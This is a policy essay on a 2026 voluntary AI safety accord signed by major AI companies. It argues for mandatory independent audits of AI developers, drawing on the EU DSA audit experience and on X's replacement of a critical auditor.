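On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

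A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report, or never gave the auditor the relevant records, would therefore face no penalty under the accord, though it could under other laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the claim that the company misled the public about its safety practices, and a company that publicly promises an outside audit gives a state a specific statement to cite in a similar case. The accord may also make a law easier to pass, because the signatories have already accepted the idea of outside auditors.

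### Whether to require audits now

The main reason to legislate is that careful developers otherwise compete at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved the right to relax some commitments if a competitor moves ahead without similar precautions. A legal minimum applies to every developer above the threshold, so none can gain time by refusing an audit.

A legal duty also stays in force when a company's owner or attitude changes. Twitter's new owner dissolved its voluntary safety council by email. Under the DSA, the same company could replace FTI, an auditor that had criticized it, with BDO, but it couldn't stop the audits or withdraw FTI's report. Anyone can still compare the two firms' reports.

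Opponents worry that early rules would write immature methods into law. The concern is serious for model tests, which can become useless within months. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that licensed verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. Experience with the DSA suggests a limit to that approach, because the law left important terms undefined and auditors used the companies' own definitions. Lawmakers can let specialists choose the tests, but someone other than the developer has to decide what counts as a pass.

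The risk of lenient auditors is better supported by evidence than the risk of frozen methods. X replaced an auditor that had criticized it with a firm that gave no opinion on the disputed duties, and the DSA allowed the change. Compulsory audits could make the problem worse, since every developer would have to buy one and some would look for the most lenient auditor. Lawmakers can make it harder to find one by having a regulator or an independent fund choose the auditor. If companies keep the choice, lawmakers could require them to get the regulator's consent before changing firms, much as US regulators gained the power to approve or remove Facebook's privacy assessor.

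A law on AI audits could also require auditors to give an opinion on every duty, including those under investigation, and protect auditors who judge honestly on the evidence they had. Factual checks, such as whether monitoring was on during a test, don't need better science, so a law could require them immediately. It could add a judgement of how dangerous a model is once evaluators can make one reliably.
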